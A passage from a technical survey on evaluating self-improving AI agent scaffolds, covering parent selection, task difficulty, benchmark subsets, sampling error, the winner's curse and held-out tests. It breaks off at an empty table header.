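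Judging agents by their families makes better use of the test results, but the results still come from the same tasks. If a task set favours Django, a whole family that is good at Django will look promising. For a new agent with no children, the family result is just its own score.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested parent selection on bank customer service tasks from the benchmark τ³-Banking and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. They paired each benchmark with two scaffolds, MiniSWE and OpenAI's Codex. The system could rewrite MiniSWE's source code but could change only outer parts of Codex, such as prompts and settings. For each of the four combinations of benchmark and scaffold, they took four finished agents, each from a different self-improvement method, and treated them as possible parents.

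Every parent produced three children through the same process of diagnosis and rewriting. The researchers ran each parent and child eight times on tasks not used to select or modify them. They defined the best parent as the one whose children improved most, on average, over its own score. They calculated how likely three existing selection rules were to choose that parent. One rule came from HyperAgents, one always chose the agent with the highest score, and one sampled agents that were the best on particular tasks.

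| Tasks | Scaffold | Average chance of choosing the best parent | Chance with a random pick | Average change in the best parent's children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | MiniSWE | 17.5% | 25% | −2.0 points |
| Banking | Codex | 8.8% | 25% | +19.6 points |
| Terminal | MiniSWE | 59.5% | 25% | +4.0 points |
| Terminal | Codex | 55.7% | 25% | +1.5 points |

The rules did worse than chance on the banking tasks and much better than chance on the terminal tasks. A rule that works well for programming may therefore work badly elsewhere. In the first combination, even the best parent's children were slightly worse than their parent.

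The percentages are less precise than they look, because each comes from a single group of four parents with three children per parent. A rule that always picks the highest score either finds the best parent or misses it, so one hit or miss changes the average of the three rules by 33 points. The pattern across the two kinds of work is based on only four groups.

*Beneath the Surface* also reports that the parent with the highest test score was never the one whose children improved most. The definition of improvement makes this result more likely, because it subtracts the parent's score. If a parent scored high by luck, its children will seem to have improved less than they did, and bad luck has the opposite effect. A strong parent may also leave its children less room to improve.

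The parent whose children improve most may not produce the best agents, either. A parent scoring 60% whose children gain two points produces better agents than a parent scoring 30% whose children gain ten. The Huxley-Gödel Machine study avoids this problem by looking at the best score that an agent's descendants reach. It found that an agent's own score gives some indication of that best score, at least on the coding tasks that guided the search.

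## What does the difficulty of the tasks change?

A fitness task helps to rank two agent versions only if one of them is more likely to solve it. A task that every version solves, or that every version fails, doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose every agent in an archive solves the same 15 of 60 tasks and fails the same 25. Only the other 20 tasks then affect the ranking. Zhang and colleagues paid $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, and at that price about $230 of each test would be spent on tasks that don't help show which agent is better.

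Very easy tasks can still help detect agents that a rewrite has broken, which is the purpose of the Darwin Gödel Machine's ten-task basic check. Very hard tasks provide failures to diagnose, and a later version of the agent may solve them.

### Tasks near even odds

Let p be an agent's chance of solving a task. The result is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average is p. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from that average, is

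p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

The variance of an agent's pass/fail result on a task is largest when its pass rate is 50%, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at a pass rate of 10% or 90%, and to zero at 0% or 100%.

A task's difficulty affects how often two agents get different results on it. If half of a large group of agents solve a task, two agents drawn at random from the group get different results 50% of the time. If 10% or 90% solve it, the two agents' results differ 18% of the time.

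Detecting an improvement also takes fewer tasks when they are of medium difficulty. Suppose a rewrite multiplies an agent's odds of success by 1.5 on every task. Its success rate would rise from 50% to 60% on medium tasks, but only from 5% to 7.3% on very hard ones. Each version would have to attempt about 200 of the medium tasks or about 860 of the hard ones for the gap to reach two standard errors.

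But variation alone doesn't make a task useful. If every agent passes a task half the time by luck, its results vary as much as possible but can't be used to tell which agent is better. For *Evo-Bench*, a benchmark of how well language models can improve a scaffold, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 different scaffolds around the same model. For each task, they calculated the correlation between a scaffold's score on that task and its average score on all the others. A high correlation means that scaffolds that do better on the other tasks also tend to do better on this one.

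They removed 397 tasks (17%) on which the correlation was zero or negative. The share ranged from 6% of the tasks in BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, to 44% in GDPval, a collection of office work. A correlation based on 12 scaffolds is imprecise, so some of the removed tasks may have been useful and some of the remaining ones may not be.

### Difficulty and the choice of parents

Tasks that cannot change the ranking of agents can still change which agent the search builds on. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents gives a ten-point lead more or less weight depending on where the two scores lie. The table compares two agents with the same number of working children.

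| Scores | Better agent's weight divided by the other's | Better agent's chance of selection if these are the only two |
|---|---|---|
| 30% against 20% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 50% against 40% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 70% against 60% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 90% against 80% | 1.03 | 51% |

If agent A solves 18 of 60 tasks and agent B solves 12, A has a 72% chance of selection. Replacing 24 tasks that neither can solve with 24 that both can raises A's total to 42 and B's to 36. A still leads by six tasks, but its chance of selection drops to 55%.

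Producing one working child halves A's weight. A still keeps its advantage on the harder set, but it falls well behind on the easier one. A hard set therefore concentrates the search on the leaders, while an easy set spreads it across agents with few children. Neither is always better, because strong selection saves effort when the leading agent really is better, but a six-task lead can also be luck.

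Fixed thresholds have a similar problem. In the Polyglot run, an agent had to solve more than 40% of ten tasks to qualify for the longer test. An agent that solves 30% of such tasks on average would qualify about 15% of the time, and one that solves 70% would qualify about 95% of the time. With a better model, the same threshold stops almost no agents instead of most of them, so the search runs many more long tests.

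On SWE-bench, the additional rule that an agent must rank in the archive's top two would still limit the number of long tests. But the curve that sets the parent weights would flatten. For an agent scoring around 72%, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the mini set, another ten percentage points would raise its weight by only about 7%. Researchers with newer models would need harder tasks or different settings to keep the selection pressure that Zhang and colleagues had in 2025.

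### Which failures can a scaffold fix?

Headroom is the share of tasks that the current agent fails but a better scaffold could solve. An agent can fail 80% of its tasks and still have almost no headroom if nearly all of those failures come from the model or from faulty tasks.

Researchers can estimate headroom by running a different scaffold with the same model. On the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench tasks, the seed agent scored 20.0%, and the human-built OpenHands scored 51.0% with the same model. If both scores come from the same 200 tasks, the seed agent had at least 31 points of headroom. The search gained 30, which brought it to about the level that human engineers had already shown to be possible with this model. That is an achievement for an automated search, but the seed agent scored low largely because its scaffold was simple.

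Huang and colleagues make the same comparison for three kinds of work. In their main experiment, the agent always runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and starts with little more than a shell tool. Nine other models each try to improve its scaffold, with up to 20 rounds of testing. The scores below come from 448 tasks that the improving models could not see.

| Kind of work | Starting scaffold | Human-built scaffolds | Best result from the nine models |
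|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| Office | 38.4 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| General agent tasks | 48.4 | 56.3 | 59.4 |

The starting agent was more than 60 points short of a perfect score on office work, but the human-built scaffold scored only 5.5 points higher. On search, it scored 35 points higher. The starting agent had no dedicated tools for searching the web or reading pages, and the improving models could add these. Office work depends more on specialised procedures, which Huang and colleagues think are harder to discover.

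A human-built scaffold gives only a minimum estimate of how well a scaffold can do, since a better one may exist. On general tasks, the best automated result was 3.1 points higher than the human-built scaffold's. The figures in the last column are also slightly inflated, because each is the highest of the nine results in its row and each model had only one run.

### Where the Self-Improving Coding Agent gained

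The Self-Improving Coding Agent shows how much the gains can differ within a single run. Robeyns and colleagues tested their agent on four kinds of tasks: repairing software (SWE-bench Verified), solving competition-style programming problems (LiveCodeBench), editing files, and finding where a codebase defines a given symbol, such as a function. The run produced 15 new versions of the agent and cost about $7,000.

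| Benchmark | Starting version | Last version | Highest score in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 17% | 51% | 53% |
| LiveCodeBench, 50 tasks | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| File editing | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Finding symbols | 35% | 40% | 43% |

Most of the improvement came on SWE-bench. The gain on LiveCodeBench was only three problems out of 50, and scores fell as low as 54% along the way. LiveCodeBench problems depend more on reasoning, which comes mainly from the model. File-editing scores had little room to rise above 82%.

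The agent often failed at finding symbols, but it had less room to improve than its score suggests. Robeyns and colleagues blame the low scores on poor data, since some of the symbols belonged to external libraries that weren't installed. The agent did improve after its ninth rewrite, when it added a tool that analyses the structure of code. They suspect this tool benefited from the tasks being mostly in Python.

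The combined score also rewards low cost and speed, which affected how difficult the tasks were. If the agent reached five minutes on a task, Robeyns and colleagues stopped it and halved its combined score for that task. They acknowledge that this limit probably lowered the starting scores, especially on SWE-bench. Much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower costs, which would have mattered less with a longer limit.

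Part of the rise from 17% to 53% therefore came from room for improvement that the time limit created. It measures something different from a rise on the same tasks with unlimited time, though this isn't necessarily a flaw, because people want fast agents. Over the run, the average time per problem fell from 130 to 115 seconds and the average cost from $1.91 to $1.70. Under the combined score, these savings together were worth about as much as 3.7 points of accuracy.

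In a separate experiment, Robeyns and colleagues tested the agent on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent improved little. Its starting version averaged 76%, although o3-mini, one of the models it used, scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA on its own at high reasoning effort. In many runs, the main agent passed the question to o3-mini.

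High starting scores therefore explain only part of the small gain. An agent that passed every question straight to o3-mini at high effort would probably have done better than the starting version. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning. On tasks like these, removing parts of the scaffold may help, but their search mostly added parts.

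### Terminal work and unfamiliar games

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found very different results in two settings. In the first, the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a minimal scaffold with one shell tool already solved 59.4% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, 69.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.3% with GPT-5.4. Rewriting the scaffold was no better than making repeated attempts with the original, and it brought no average gain on held-out tasks.

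They suggest that the benchmark leaves little room for improvement. A shell and a basic prompt may be enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the models themselves. Other possible reasons they mention are that current models are not good enough at revising a scaffold, or that their developers have already trained them for this kind of task.

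The logs partly support the idea of limited headroom. The rewrites fixed failures in which the agent knew roughly what to do but wasted its time. On one task, it had to train an image classifier but kept checking on a slow download until time ran out. It passed after new instructions told it to use another source for the data and stop checking in a loop. But some hard tasks remained unsolved after every kind of edit. These tasks required specialised reasoning or had constraints that the scaffold could not change.

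The second setting was ARC-AGI-3, which has 25 public games. In each game, the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out the rules and the goal for itself. To score a level, the number of actions a human needs is divided by the number the agent needs, and the result is squared, with a cap slightly above human performance. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a human therefore gets 25% for the level. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, this score can rise when the agent completes the same levels in fewer actions.

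The researchers compared a fixed scaffold with two that the agent could change as it played. In the first, the agent could keep notes about the game. In the second, it could also write its own tools, reusable instructions and automatic rules. All three had the same limit of 2,000 actions per game.

| Model | Fixed scaffold | Notes only | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
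| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

Scores rose by about 80% with both models, while the number of completed levels rose by less than 40%. Part of the gain in scores therefore came from finishing levels in fewer actions.

Some games also left more room for improvement than others. With the fixed scaffold, Opus 4.8 already scored 100 on five games. When it could change the full scaffold, its score stayed at 100 on two of these and fell slightly on the other three. The whole gain therefore came from games where it had scored below 100, and its score fell on only one of those.

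One game shows how hard it can be to tell a model's failure from a scaffold's. With notes only, GPT-5.6 Terra completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. With the full scaffold, it wrote a tool for matching symbols on the screen and finished all six levels in 256 actions. Its main difficulty was reading the screen accurately, which a small program could do for it, but the first result alone could have suggested that the model could not understand the game.

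Wang, Zhu and colleagues chose models and settings for which the games would be neither too easy nor impossible. Claude Opus 5.0 reportedly scores 100 on all 25 games with the notes-only scaffold, so the same games would leave that model no room for improvement. The room for improvement therefore depends on the tasks, the model and the scaffold, and researchers can adjust it by changing any of the three.

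They also tested five longer games from the EdgeBench benchmark, including the dungeon game NetHack and a theme-park simulator. Each run lasted 12 hours and started from a scaffold built by the model's developer. Letting the agent change the scaffold raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These relative gains of 13.3% and 8.5% are much smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse when it could change the scaffold on the game where its fixed scaffold had scored highest (88.0).

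In both sets of games, the agent adapted its scaffold to one game at a time and was scored on that same game. The results show that changing a scaffold can help an agent learn an unfamiliar game, but the experiments did not test whether the search can produce a reusable agent that does better on new games, which is the aim of systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

These results also don't prove that headroom explains the difference from Terminal-Bench. The games gave more detailed feedback and were less familiar to the models, and the researchers used newer models and better starting scaffolds for them. Adapting the scaffold to each task probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the researchers also tried this on Terminal-Bench, where it showed no clear advantage over repeated attempts. A cleaner experiment would vary only the difficulty, for example by running the same search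 on the easier and harder halves of one benchmark.

### Choosing tasks for headroom

Researchers can also select tasks that the current agent fails. Huang and colleagues did this to choose tasks for producing the 12 scaffolds in their sensitivity test. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt each of 11,322 candidate tasks several times. They then reserved 58% of the places for tasks on which it scored zero every time, and only 0.5% for tasks on which it averaged above 75%. Within each level of difficulty, they preferred tasks that took the agent many steps.

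Choosing harder tasks mainly helps to avoid wasting the budget. If an agent already solves most of a benchmark, a random sample spends most of the budget on tasks that cannot show improvement. Tasks that require long attempts may also give the scaffold more chances to help, for instance by managing the agent's time or tracking what it has tried. But a task may score zero because it is faulty or beyond the model's ability, so a low score should be only one of the selection criteria.

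Selecting tasks that are sensitive to the scaffold addresses this, but it could favor the models that produced the scaffolds, because the selected tasks are the ones that responded to the kinds of changes those models tend to make. The 12 scaffolds in *Evo-Bench* came from four models, and three of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, later took the top three places on the benchmark. They may simply be the best at this work, but the selection could also have helped them. Using scaffolds from models that are not tested on the benchmark would avoid the problem.

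In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built their final test from tasks that two models had already failed. Their system leaves the agent unchanged and collects lessons from its attempts in a shared knowledge base. To test whether the lessons help on new tasks, they took 80 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 175 Polyglot exercises that the system had not used. They ran GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 once on each task without the lessons, kept the tasks that both models failed, and drew 20 at random from each benchmark. Selecting tasks this way makes the baseline score low.

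This method can easily produce a false improvement. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It fails about 50 of them on the first run. If researchers keep only those 50 and run the same agent on them again, it solves about 25. Its score on those tasks rises from 0% to 50%, even though the agent hasn't changed. This effect is called regression to the mean. Tasks selected because the agent failed them include many on which it was unlucky, and it is unlikely to be unlucky on all of them again.

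Wang, Yoon and colleagues avoided the error by running the baseline three more times, separately from the run they had used for selection. Their results show how large the effect can be. The last column uses lessons produced with GPT-5.4-mini.

| Benchmark and model | Selection run | New baseline | With lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 13.3% | 28.3% |
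| Polyglot, GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| Polyglot, Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |

When GPT-5.4-mini retried the ARC puzzles it had previously failed, it solved 23.3% of them without any help. Using the selection run, where it had solved none of them, as the baseline would have put the gain from the lessons at 43.3 points instead of 20. Across the four rows, between 28% and 54% of the apparent gain would have been false.

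The new baseline makes the comparison fair for these tasks, but a gain of 20 points on puzzles that both models had failed does not imply the same gain on a random sample of the benchmark. The test would also be unlikely to show if the lessons caused a model to fail puzzles it used to solve, because it leaves out every puzzle that either model solved in the selection run. Testing a random sample as well would reveal such losses.

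Seven of the 20 Polyglot test exercises were also among the tasks that produced the lessons, though in a different programming language. Some of the gain on Polyglot could therefore come from remembering those exercises.

The same problem can arise inside a search when researchers judge a rewrite by the failed task that prompted it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues count a token-counting task among their Terminal-Bench successes, but the agent failed it in the first and third rounds and passed it in the second, fourth and fifth. A single pass after a rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the rewrite fixed anything. Repeatedly running the old version on the same task would show how often it passes without the change.

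## How far can a score on a small subset mislead?

An agent's score on a subset can differ from its score on the whole benchmark for two reasons. The subset may be easier or harder for the agent than the rest of the benchmark. The agent may also solve different tasks if it runs again, because a language model's output is partly random.

If researchers draw n tasks at random and the agent attempts each one once, the standard error of its score is

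√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of the whole benchmark that the agent solves on average. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of p.

### Two errors in one formula

The formula covers both errors, and it is possible to separate them. Let q be the agent's chance of solving a particular task. Then p(1 − p) is the sum of two parts:

- the variance of q across tasks, which is the error from drawing particular tasks
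- the average of q(1 − q), which is the error from running the agent only once

Suppose an agent solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks. If it always solves the same tasks and fails the others, a rerun on the same subset gives the same score, so all of the error comes from which tasks the researchers drew. If it instead has a 40% chance of solving each task, the choice of tasks doesn't matter, and all of the error comes from chance in the single run.

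*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's word choice least random. The tasks were the same each time, so all of this variation came from rerunning the agents.

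The last column of the table scales that 1.5-point figure to smaller sets, assuming they have a similar mix of reliable and unreliable tasks.

| Tasks | Average share solved | Standard error from the formula | Part due to reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 15.5 points | about 11 points |
| 60 | 40% | 6.3 points | about 4.3 points |
| 200 | 50% | 3.5 points | about 2.4 points |
| 500 | 50% | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |

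The true rerun error in the Darwin Gödel Machine could be larger, because Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 throughout. Rerun error can also be much smaller when an agent is close to perfect. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The agent averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and got the same score in every run on 48 of the 50 tasks.

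Variation between reruns matters most during a search, because the agents mostly face the same tasks. An easy subset raises every agent's score and leaves their ranking much the same. If two agents that each solve 40% of tasks were tested on separate random sets of 60, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 9 points. If they were tested on a shared set that suited both equally well, the standard error would be about 6 points.

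Even 6 points is a lot compared with the gains researchers want to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They calculated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Nine runs, or 4,500 attempts, would cost about $26,000 per agent at the price Zhang and colleagues paid. By the same arithmetic, a single run on 60 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 17 points or more. The best agents of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine were only about 3 points apart on the same 60 tasks.

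For a fixed number of attempts, trying new tasks usually helps more than repeating the same ones, because new tasks reduce both errors. Suppose an agent solves half of a benchmark and its rerun error is as in the table. Trying 200 tasks once each gives a standard error of 3.5 points, while trying 50 tasks four times each gives about 5.8.

Measuring the rerun error itself still requires repeated runs. The coding benchmark DeepSWE publishes four results per task for each configuration. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing coding agents cheaply, repeatedly picks one of the four at random to estimate how much a comparison would change if the agents ran again.

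### The best of 40 agents

A search doesn't just score agents. It also picks the highest score, and this adds the winner's curse to the ordinary error.

Suppose a search produces 40 agents, about as many as the working agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, and that each of them truly solves 40% of tasks. On 60 tasks, their scores have a standard error of 6.3 points. The highest of 40 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best agent would therefore score about

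40 + 2.16 × 6.3 ≈ 54%,

although it is no better than the other 39.

This is an upper bound if all agents in the search take the same tasks, because part of the 6.3 points then raises or lowers all the scores together. With only the rerun error of 4.3 points, the best score would be about 49%. If the agents were equally good overall but had different strengths, the best score would be between that and the upper bound.

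A longer test reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it if the original tasks are included. Suppose an agent that can solve 40% of tasks scores 54% on the first 60. It has solved about 32, which is 8 more than expected. It would solve about 56 of the next 140, for a total of 88 of 200, or 44%. Counting only the 140 new tasks would give 40% on average. The Darwin Gödel Machine's longer test combines old and new tasks, so this effect could make its best SWE-bench score of 50.0% a few points too high. Choosing the highest score among the agents that took the longer test could add a little more.

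Luck alone cannot explain the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%. If all 41 working agents had been only as good as the seed agent, the best of them would have scored about 31% on the first 60 tasks and 23% on all 200.

In a real search, the agents also differ in ability, and the more they differ, the less luck contributes to a high score. Suppose abilities and errors are both normally distributed, and the errors have a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the agents' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 84% of an agent's lead over the average is real. If that standard deviation is only 3 points, about a third of the lead is real. Small improvements late in a search are therefore the least trustworthy.

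Luck can also affect the search itself. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, an agent that scores 54% is about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as an equally good one that scores 40%. It keeps this advantage until it has produced more working children, unless a longer test corrects its score. Its children are tested separately, so the lucky score doesn't carry over to them, but any code that happens to suit these tasks does. Testing the children on the same tasks cannot show whether that code helps elsewhere.

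Economists have studied the general problem, for example in *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024). *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines it in self-improving AI agents.

### Polyglot: 50 tasks against 225

Zhang and colleagues tested the first and best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run on both the 50-task subset and the full benchmark, so the two scores can be compared directly. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks and estimates the results on the other 175 tasks.

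| Tasks | Seed agent | Best agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of 50 | 7 (14.0%) | 19 (38.0%) | 24 points |
| Full benchmark, 225 | 32 (14.2%) | 69 (30.7%) | 16 points |
| The other 175, estimated | 25 (14.3%) | 50 (28.6%) | 14 points |

The last row assumes that each agent solved as many of the 50 tasks in the full test as it had during the search. If the full test was a fresh run, the best agent probably solved fewer of them the second time, because it was selected partly for its first score. It would then have solved more of the other 175. If it solved 16 of the 50, for example, it would have solved 53 of the 175, or 30.3%. Nine of the 175 tasks were also in the ten-task screening list, so not all of them were new.

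Most of the gain is real. The improvement on the full benchmark is more than four standard errors, and the seed agent's score roughly doubled even on tasks outside the subset. But the subset overstated the gain, which was 24 points there and about 60% as large on the other tasks.

The seed agent did equally well inside and outside the subset, so these 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. Only the best agent did better inside. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, since the search selected the best agent for its score but not the seed agent. Rewrites that adapted the agent to the subset would produce it too. The difference between 38.0% and 28.6% is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance in which tasks were drawn.

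Rerunning the best agent several times on the same 50 tasks would help separate these explanations. If its average fell to about 30%, the original score was mostly luck. If it stayed near 38%, the agent really is better at those tasks. Five reruns would cost roughly $20.

### What the repeat runs show

The best agents from the three Polyglot runs by Zhang and colleagues averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If each run was scored on 50 tasks, the three scores must have been 38%, 42% and 42%. The main result of 38.0% would then be the lowest of the three, so Zhang and colleagues would not have picked their luckiest run.

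The repeated runs show that the search works more than once. The parents, diagnosed failures and rewrites could all differ between runs, yet the best agents solved 19, 21 and 21 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues probably used the same 50 tasks in all three runs, since they list only one subset, though they don't say so explicitly. If so, the standard deviation of 2.3 points leaves out the error that comes from which tasks were picked. A different 50 tasks might have given higher or lower scores in all three runs.

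Similar results across runs don't rule out the winner's curse either. In the earlier example with 40 equally good agents, the best score is too high by up to 14 points on average but varies by only about 3 points from one search to the next. The highest of many scores varies less than a single score because nearly every search produces at least one agent with a lucky score.

A better test would draw a new subset for each run and score all three winners on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report a full-benchmark score for only one winner, although this scoring takes few resources.

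### Tasks that share an exercise

The standard error formula also assumes that each task provides separate evidence. Many Polyglot tasks do not, because the benchmark includes the same exercise in several programming languages. An agent that misunderstands the exercise in Java may misunderstand it in Rust too.

Of the 50 tasks in the subset, 22 share their exercise with at least one other, because "wordy" appears in four versions and nine other exercises appear in two. If an agent always passed or failed all the versions of an exercise together, the 50 tasks would carry only as much information as 31 independent ones. For an agent that solves 40%, the standard error would rise from 6.9 to 8.8 percentage points. The real effect is probably smaller, since the languages make different demands.

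The ten screening tasks also overlap with the subset. The Python "dominoes" task is in both lists, and three other screening tasks are versions of exercises in the subset: "dominoes" in Go, "sgf-parsing" in Java and "bowling" in Rust. An agent that is good at these exercises therefore has an advantage both in qualifying for the longer test and in the test itself.

The same problem weakens a test on the remaining 175 tasks. Wang, Yoon and colleagues produced their lessons from the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 tasks, so seven of their 20 test tasks repeated an exercise from that set.

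This leak matters less for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves general code and doesn't store notes about exercises. Still, the estimated 28.6% on the other 175 tasks comes partly from exercises that the search had already used. Researchers can avoid this by splitting Polyglot by exercise, so that all language versions of "wordy", for example, are on the same side of the split.

The SWE-bench subset has a related weakness because its first 60 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. The formula applies to tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how far the score on these tasks is from the score on all 12 projects. Adding more Django tasks would reduce the error only for Django.

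### Can researchers compute a better subset?

Researchers can use earlier agents' results on every task to choose a subset that would have reproduced those results, rather than drawing tasks at random. Aggarwal and colleagues did this for OSWorld, using the results of nine agent configurations on 295 tasks. Their method treats two tasks as similar if the same agents tend to do well on both, then looks for a subset that contains the main patterns in the full set and few near-duplicates.

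To test the method, they left out one agent at a time, selected tasks using the other eight, and used the subset to estimate the missing agent's score on the full benchmark. With 32 tasks, the average errors were:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Their method | 4.4 points |
| Random, balanced by difficulty | 5.1 points |
| Fully random | 5.9 points |
| Statistical model of task difficulty and agent ability | 8.1 points |

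Careful selection helped somewhat, but the most elaborate statistical method did worse than a random draw, possibly because data from only eight agents was too little to learn from.

The final OSWorld subset has 50 tasks and an error of 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for a random draw balanced by difficulty. However, the error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51. A single task should not halve the error, so the good result at 50 is probably partly luck. How many tasks can be dropped also depends on the benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0, the rule for preserving the ranking of agents required 52 of 63 tasks.

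They also tried having a coding agent invent the selection method. They gave it six models' results on 107 OSWorld 2.0 tasks and asked it to find a way to choose 32 tasks and estimate the full score from them. After each attempt, the agent saw the average error when its method predicted one of the six models' scores from the other five. They kept a seventh model's results hidden from the agent.

| | At the start | At the end |
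|---|---|---|
| Error on the six models | 2.43 points | 0.01 points |
| Error on the hidden model | 3.90 points | 4.00 points |

Across 34 candidate methods, the coding agent almost eliminated the error on the six models it could see, but its estimate for the hidden seventh didn't improve. With enough freedom, a method can match six models almost exactly without capturing anything that applies to another. Because there was only one hidden model, the result doesn't show that such a search always fails, but it does show that a score means little once a search has used it many times. The Darwin Gödel Machine did much better in its Polyglot check, perhaps because its subset had 50 tasks and its rewrites were mostly general.

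### Do old subsets work for evolved agents?

In a self-improvement search, the subset has to rank agents that did not exist when researchers chose it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested how well subsets do this across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. In one test, Ndzomga selected tasks using all scaffolds except one, then used those tasks to assess agents built on the excluded scaffold.

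Small subsets predicted agents' rankings much better than their scores. Across the different tests, the best selection methods had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order. With a new scaffold, they put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The accuracy of the predicted scores, measured by R², dropped much further, from 0.90 when similar agents were available for the selection to 0.65 for a new scaffold. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² was below zero, although the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

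A new scaffold may make the chosen tasks easier for every agent that uses it. Every predicted score is then too high, but the agents' ranking stays the same.

Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. This removes 44–70% of the tasks and ranks agents more reliably than a random draw of the same size. The rule doesn't work for every benchmark, because SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four tasks in that range. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites a study in which simple random sampling remained hard to beat, particularly for systems whose results weren't used to select the tasks.

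A small subset would probably rank agents less accurately inside a self-improvement search. Ndzomga's agents came from public leaderboards and used many different models, so some were far better than others. The agents in a search's archive share a model and much of their code, so they are probably closer in ability. If a subset misorders 10% of pairs on a leaderboard, the errors are probably concentrated among agents of similar ability, and a search mostly compares such agents.

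Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds each, so most of the evidence on new scaffolds comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 101 agents on 23 scaffolds.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. Suppose a rewrite gains ten tasks on a benchmark and loses ten others. If the subset contains more of the gains than the losses, the new version looks better even though its overall score is the same. Choosing the subset from the results of older scaffolds does not prevent this, because the older agents solved a different set of tasks.

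The 30–70% rule also becomes less reliable as agents improve. It excludes a task that only 10% of earlier agents solved, so the subset score would not reflect a rewrite that raised the success rate on that task to 60%. Some tasks in the subset would also become too easy to separate the newer agents. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark from time to time, particularly after a large jump in ability, and Aggarwal and colleagues warn that their subsets may need rechecking as agents change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the best score rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks, so a subset chosen for the seed agent could have been out of date before the run ended.

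## Do the gains survive on tasks kept out of the search?

An agent's score on its fitness tasks can rise because its scaffold has improved, or because the search has made many attempts at those tasks and kept whatever worked. Held-out tasks help separate these explanations. Two studies from 2026 used such tasks on nearly the same benchmark, and one found no average gain while the other found a small one.

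### Rewriting the scaffold or just trying again

Wang, Zhu and colleagues began with the usual set-up, which uses the same tasks for the search and the final score. Their tasks were the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1. If a search uses the test results for these tasks, every round gives the agent another attempt at them. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. So the number of solved tasks can grow even if no rewrite helps. To find out what the rewriting adds, researchers have to give the original agent the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

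The study used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a method in which a language model reads reports on an agent's attempts and rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and memory. Every method in the table had five attempts per task and access to the test results. The scores are averages over three models.

| Method | Score of the returned attempt | Solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
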